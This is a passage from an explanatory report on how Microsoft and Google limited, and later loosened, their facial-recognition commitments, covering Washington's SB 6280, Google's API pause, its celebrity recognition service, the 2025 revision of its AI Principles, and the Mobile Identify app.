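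In April 2019, Microsoft president Brad Smith described at Stanford University sales that the company had refused. A California law enforcement agency had wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft had concluded that officers would wrongly hold women and minorities more often, because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men. It had also refused to equip cameras across the capital of a country that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "not free". But it had agreed to supply an American prison, according to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, because it thought the setting was limited and the technology would make the prison safer.

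These refusals count in Microsoft's favour, since it presumably gave up money. They also show the limits of the law Smith was promoting. Checking each stopped driver once is not ongoing surveillance of a specified individual, so his rule would probably have let the California agency buy the technology from a competitor, as long as a person reviewed the matches.

Microsoft reported in June 2018 that broader training data had cut its errors in recognising the gender of people with darker skin by a factor of 20. If identification improved in the same way, Microsoft's objection to scanning drivers would fade, but the ACLU's objection to routine identification by police would remain. The public also could not easily check Microsoft's refusals, because the company would not name the customers it had turned down.

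### Washington State's law

Microsoft had a chance to turn its ideas into law in Washington, its home state. It was a key lobbyist for Senate Bill 6280, GeekWire reported, and the bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft when he was not in the legislature. The version that first passed the state senate allowed state and local agencies to conduct "ongoing surveillance" only with a court order or in an emergency, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. This closely resembled Smith's 2018 proposal.

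A Microsoft representative testified for the bill in the state house. The ACLU of Washington and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs testified against it, presumably for opposite reasons. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* (2020), some opponents said that the bill put weak restrictions on "just one narrow surveillance use" and had no consequences for agencies that failed to report what they did. Others said that it would hamper the police.

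The house strengthened the bill by requiring a warrant for any surveillance and letting people sue if an agency harmed them by breaking the rules. The final text, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), kept some of these changes and dropped others. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020, and it took effect in July 2021.

Under this law, the city that scans every passer-by would need a warrant. The law covers both ongoing surveillance and "real-time or near real-time identification", with exceptions for emergencies and court-approved searches for missing people. Its definition of ongoing surveillance includes tracking someone through old records, a point Smith had left unclear. It also forbids agencies to use face recognition to record anyone's exercise of free speech rights, which should rule out a list of people at a protest.

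But the law still lets police take a single image from last week's footage and search a mugshot database for the face without a warrant, though they may not arrest someone on the basis of a match alone. They can also follow an unidentified person from camera to camera for up to 48 hours, provided they do not link the data to anything that would reveal who the person is. Police with a warrant to look for one suspect in live footage would presumably still scan everyone else in view. The final law omits the house's provision letting injured people sue.

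Smith called the law a "significant breakthrough" in a post that GZERO Media republished, and said that no other state or nation had passed one like it. The ACLU of Washington had backed two rival bills that would have imposed a moratorium. It was especially unhappy that Inslee had vetoed, for lack of funding, a task force that would have had eight seats for advocates for heavily surveilled communities. In the *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, Jennifer Lee, who ran the group's technology project, said that those communities should decide "not just how face surveillance technology should be used, but if".

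The final law weakens both sides' arguments. Legislators restricted general scanning without banning face recognition, which the coalition had treated as impossible when it said that "only" an end to government use would do. But Microsoft had been content with weaker restrictions, and the bill improved while critics were pressing for stronger ones. The law also doesn't bind federal agencies, so it could not have replaced the commitment that the coalition wanted from Microsoft.

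### The June 2020 pledge

On 11 June 2020, the day after Amazon announced its moratorium and Ozer publicly urged Microsoft to follow, Smith pledged that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Matt Cagle, rather than Ozer, responded for the ACLU.

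Smith had now agreed, at least for police, that the law should come before sales, as the coalition had asked. He also had less reason to worry about competitors, because IBM and Amazon had withdrawn in the same week. Unlike Amazon's original moratorium, the pledge had no end date. Smith's condition for resuming sales was a national law, which Congress has not passed.

Smith's promise was much narrower than the January 2019 request. It did not cover police in other countries, and because it was limited to police departments, it also left out prisons like the one Microsoft had agreed to supply. It did not clearly cover customers who build their own face recognition on Microsoft's cloud computers, which Smith had said in 2018 was harder for the company to control.

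The largest gap in Microsoft's pledge was the federal government. Six days after the pledge, correspondence between Microsoft and the federal Drug Enforcement Administration became public. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU pointed out that Microsoft had not ruled out sales to federal agencies and had refused to say whether it would make them, Redmond Channel Partner (2020) reported. The coalition had worried about federal agencies from the beginning because some of them carry out deportations.

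Smith's point about competition still applies to those agencies. In 2026 the US Marshals Service is considering Amazon's Rekognition for its prisoner records, so a federal body that could not buy from Microsoft could still approach at least one other large supplier. A national law could remove that option. Amazon could also remove it by making a promise as broad as the one the coalition requested, though specialist vendors would remain.

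## What did Google promise, and why did Ozer call it a first step?

Google promised that its cloud division would not sell one kind of face recognition service to any customer, public or private, until Google decided that it had settled certain questions. Ozer welcomed the announcement, but she wanted Google to rule out face surveillance altogether.

On 13 December 2018, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote that, unlike some other companies, Google Cloud would not sell "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The promise came near the end of a Google blog post that mostly introduced a project with a Thai hospital to detect diabetic eye disease. Walker wrote that face recognition could help people with disabilities and help find missing persons, but that it needed care to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes".

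### The limits of the pause

Walker spoke only for Google Cloud, which sells computing services to organisations, but some of Google's consumer products recognise faces. Google's *Response to Request for Information* (2022), written for the White House, explained that the owner of a Nest home camera could teach it to recognise particular people and receive an alert when they appeared. The owner has to opt in, but Google did not mention asking visitors for their consent.

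The pause also covered only general-purpose services, like Amazon's Rekognition. It would not cover a service that recognised only faces chosen by Google, for a use Google had approved. Google drew this distinction deliberately. In 2018 it had commissioned a human rights review of face recognition from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy. It then decided against a general-purpose API and told its product teams to concentrate on "narrowly focused solutions".

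Google was vaguest about how long the pause would last. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Walker did not name the questions Google wanted answered, or say whether it would refuse police and military buyers. Google also only had to work through those questions, which is easier than removing the dangers. It could study the risks, decide they were acceptable and start selling, without anyone outside the company agreeing. Microsoft's June 2020 pledge at least depended on a national law, and anyone can check whether a law has passed.

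Google's pause, though, covered more customers than any promise Amazon or Microsoft later made. Those promises applied only to police, so each company had to decide which customers counted as police. Because Google's pause applied to everyone, a police force could not get around it by buying through a contractor. The promise was also easy to make, since Google had no such service to withdraw.

### Ozer's response and the ACLU's paraphrase

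The ACLU (2018) described the announcement differently that day. It wrote that Google had never sold a "facial recognition surveillance product" and would not sell one while the technology's dangers remained unaddressed. The ACLU thus applied a statement about Google Cloud to the whole company. It also added the word "surveillance", which Walker had not used, making a general product decision sound like a refusal to help governments watch people. And it replaced Google's unnamed questions with a much harder condition, that someone address the dangers.

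Ozer's comment reflected the same reading. "This is a strong first step," she said, and Google had shown it had "a moral compass". She also said Google had made clear that companies must stop ignoring the harm to immigrants and people of colour, though Walker had mentioned neither group. She was crediting Google with the campaign's own argument, perhaps to make it more embarrassing for the company to back down.

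Ozer also called the announcement "a victory for Google's employees" because they had pushed for the AI Principles behind it. Google published these principles in June 2018, after staff protested over Project Maven, and Walker cited them in his post.

In the rest of her statement, Ozer explained why this was only a first step. She promised to "put Google's feet to the fire" so that it would not "build or sell" a face surveillance product that violated people's rights. Walker had addressed only what Google's cloud division would offer, not what Google might build. Ozer also renewed the call on Amazon and Microsoft to stop supplying governments, and she could now point to a large competitor that had chosen to wait. A day earlier, the New York City Council had asked Amazon about its relationship with ICE, and the company had answered that it provided Rekognition to a variety of government agencies.

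### The attempt to make the pause permanent

In its January 2019 letter, the coalition asked Google to turn the pause into a full commitment. The letter repeated the ACLU's paraphrase but dropped the word "surveillance", so Google appeared to have promised not to sell any "facial recognition product" until the dangers were addressed. The coalition also argued that only an end to government use would be enough. Under that wording and that argument, Google could not have sold face recognition for as long as any government used it, but Google had not accepted either one.

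The coalition also relied on Google's AI Principles, which listed four kinds of technology that the company would not design or deploy, including those that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In the letter the ACLU published, the coalition wrote that selling a face surveillance product that the government could use "will never be consistent with these Principles". It also quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the industry "just can't build it and then fix it". Ozer used a very similar phrase that day, "break then fix".

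Holding a company to its own words is a sensible tactic, and Ozer had also used it when she reminded Amazon that it called itself "customer-centric". But the clause was weaker than the coalition made it sound. It ruled out surveillance that broke accepted norms, and Google did not say which norms. Police in many democracies already used face recognition, so Google could have argued that selling it to them broke none.

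Another passage in the principles would have helped the coalition more. Google had promised to consider how "adaptable to a harmful use" a technology was, and a general-purpose API is adaptable by design. But this was only one factor for Google to weigh, so it doesn't support the word "never".

Google planned to have an external advisory council spend a whole day testing its draft policy on face recognition. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2019), wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the Google staff she had talked to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Google dissolved the council before its first meeting. By January 2022, Google still had not made the commitment that the coalition wanted. It told the White House that it would not offer general-purpose face recognition APIs "before working through key technology and policy questions",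 almost exactly what Walker had written three years earlier.

### A test case: celebrity recognition

On 30 October 2019, less than a year after Walker's post, Google Cloud began selling a service that identified people by their faces. It was for media companies that wanted to search their archives for particular performers. The software compared each face it found in an image with a gallery of celebrities and returned the name of any match, according to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*. Police perform the same basic operation when they compare a face with mugshots.

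Google's restrictions were much tighter than Amazon's. Customers had to show in a manual review that they were established media or entertainment companies, or partners of one. They could use the service only on professionally produced material, such as films and sports broadcasts. Google chose which faces the service could recognize, and its list held thousands of actors and athletes who appeared on screen for a living. Barnes and Schwartz (2019) wrote in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* that customers could not add anyone, "even for private use". Celebrities could ask Google to remove them.

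The consultancy BSR reviewed the plan before launch. Google paid for the review, but BSR kept editorial control. The review did not cover data on how well the software performed. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) recommended a narrow definition of celebrity, an opt-out and a list of approved customers, and Google adopted all three. BSR also warned that Google would have limited insight into how customers used the service.

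Amazon had the same problem with Rekognition, but it was less serious for Google because Google's gallery was fixed. If a sheriff's office had somehow gained access and uploaded footage of a march, it could have identified only famous actors and athletes.

The service therefore fits the pause Walker announced, since customers could choose neither the faces nor the purpose. But it is inconsistent with the coalition's version, in which Google had promised to sell no face recognition product at all. It is less clear whether the service met the coalition's actual request, for no product that "could be used by governments". Governments could not buy it, but BSR expected that police might start demanding data from media companies, for example about where a celebrity had been. That risk is real, but far smaller than the risk from a searchable database of ordinary people.

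Google has since closed the service. Google Cloud announced the closure in September 2024 and shut down the image version a year later. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives the same dates for the video version.

### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the clause that the coalition had relied on. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the change removed the whole list of technologies Google would not pursue. Google explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were in a "global competition" to lead in it. It said companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

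Google's new text, *Our AI Principles*, does not mention surveillance. Google now says it will proceed where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and will use oversight and due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called this reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

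That is a little harsh, because a company that cites international law can still be criticised for breaking it. But the revision weakened the campaigners' position. Under the old clause they could argue that a sale belonged to a forbidden category. Now they have to persuade Google that the sale's risks outweigh its benefits.

The old wording was still online in July 2026 on another Google policy page, *Our approach to facial recognition*, which says that face recognition should not be used in surveillance that "violates internationally accepted norms". The page contains no ban on government customers and does not mention the pause on general-purpose APIs.

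The revision did not end the pause, which had never been part of the principles. Google Cloud's Vision API, its main image-analysis service, finds faces in a picture and estimates attributes such as emotion or whether someone is wearing a hat, but it does not identify the person. Google Cloud's *Detect faces* states that "Specific individual Facial Recognition is not supported." Almost eight years after Walker's post, Google still seems to be keeping its promise. The best evidence is what it sells, since its current policy page no longer makes the promise explicitly.

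### Google's part in other people's surveillance

Walker's pause applied to face recognition that Google itself would offer. Recent reporting is mostly about Google helping governments run or distribute technology made by others.

The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (April 2025) revealed that Google Cloud was part of a plan to modernise surveillance towers in Arizona. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, wanted its cameras to detect approaching people and vehicles automatically. The Intercept reported that CBP was buying the image-analysis software from IBM and Equitus. According to Latin Times (2025), Google's cloud was in the middle of the data flow.

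The towers can detect someone walking towards the border without identifying them, and nothing in this reporting shows that the towers recognise faces, so the project does not break the pause. But five years earlier Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had told employees that the company was not working on any projects connected with immigration enforcement at the southern border, and the project is harder to reconcile with that assurance.

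A second case does involve face recognition. On 30 October 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Mobile Identify, a CBP app for local and state police with powers to enforce immigration law, became available on Google Play, Google's app store. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. 404 Media's *Google Has Chosen a Side in Trump's Mass Deportation Effort* reported that 596 agencies had the relevant agreements with ICE at the time.

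Google distributed the app, as it does apps from banks and airlines, but did not sell CBP the face recognition. Walker's promise did not cover distributing apps, and on a natural reading, neither did the coalition's request that Google not release a face recognition product of its own. Ozer had set a broader standard in December 2018, when she said companies must "make sure their products can't be used to attack communities". An app store is also a product, and Google decides which apps it carries. It had recently removed Red Dot, an app for reporting sightings of ICE officers, saying the app put the officers at risk.

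Google defended hosting Mobile Identify by saying that it was "only usable with an official government login", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That defense does not address the concern of the campaigners, who objected to government use, though it might reassure people who feared that strangers would use the app to identify them.

Biometric Update reported that the app disappeared from Google Play in December 2025. Google said it had not removed the app and referred questions to the developer. 404 Media's *DHS’s Immigrant-Hunting App Removed from Google Play Store* cited a source who said "hundreds" of Google employees had objected to the app, but it is not known whether they had any influence. The app had still not returned in June 2026. By then, 404 Media had obtained a government document, reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026),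 describing what appears to be the same app under another name. The app would check faces against more than 250 million government records, and potentially more than a thousand agencies could use it.

Nathan Freed Wessler, speaking for the ACLU, and the security researcher Cooper Quintin, speaking for EFF, criticised that plan. Ozer, who became EFF's executive director that month, was not quoted. She briefly praised Google in June 2020, but no later comment by her on Google's pause, its revised principles or Mobile Identify has been found.
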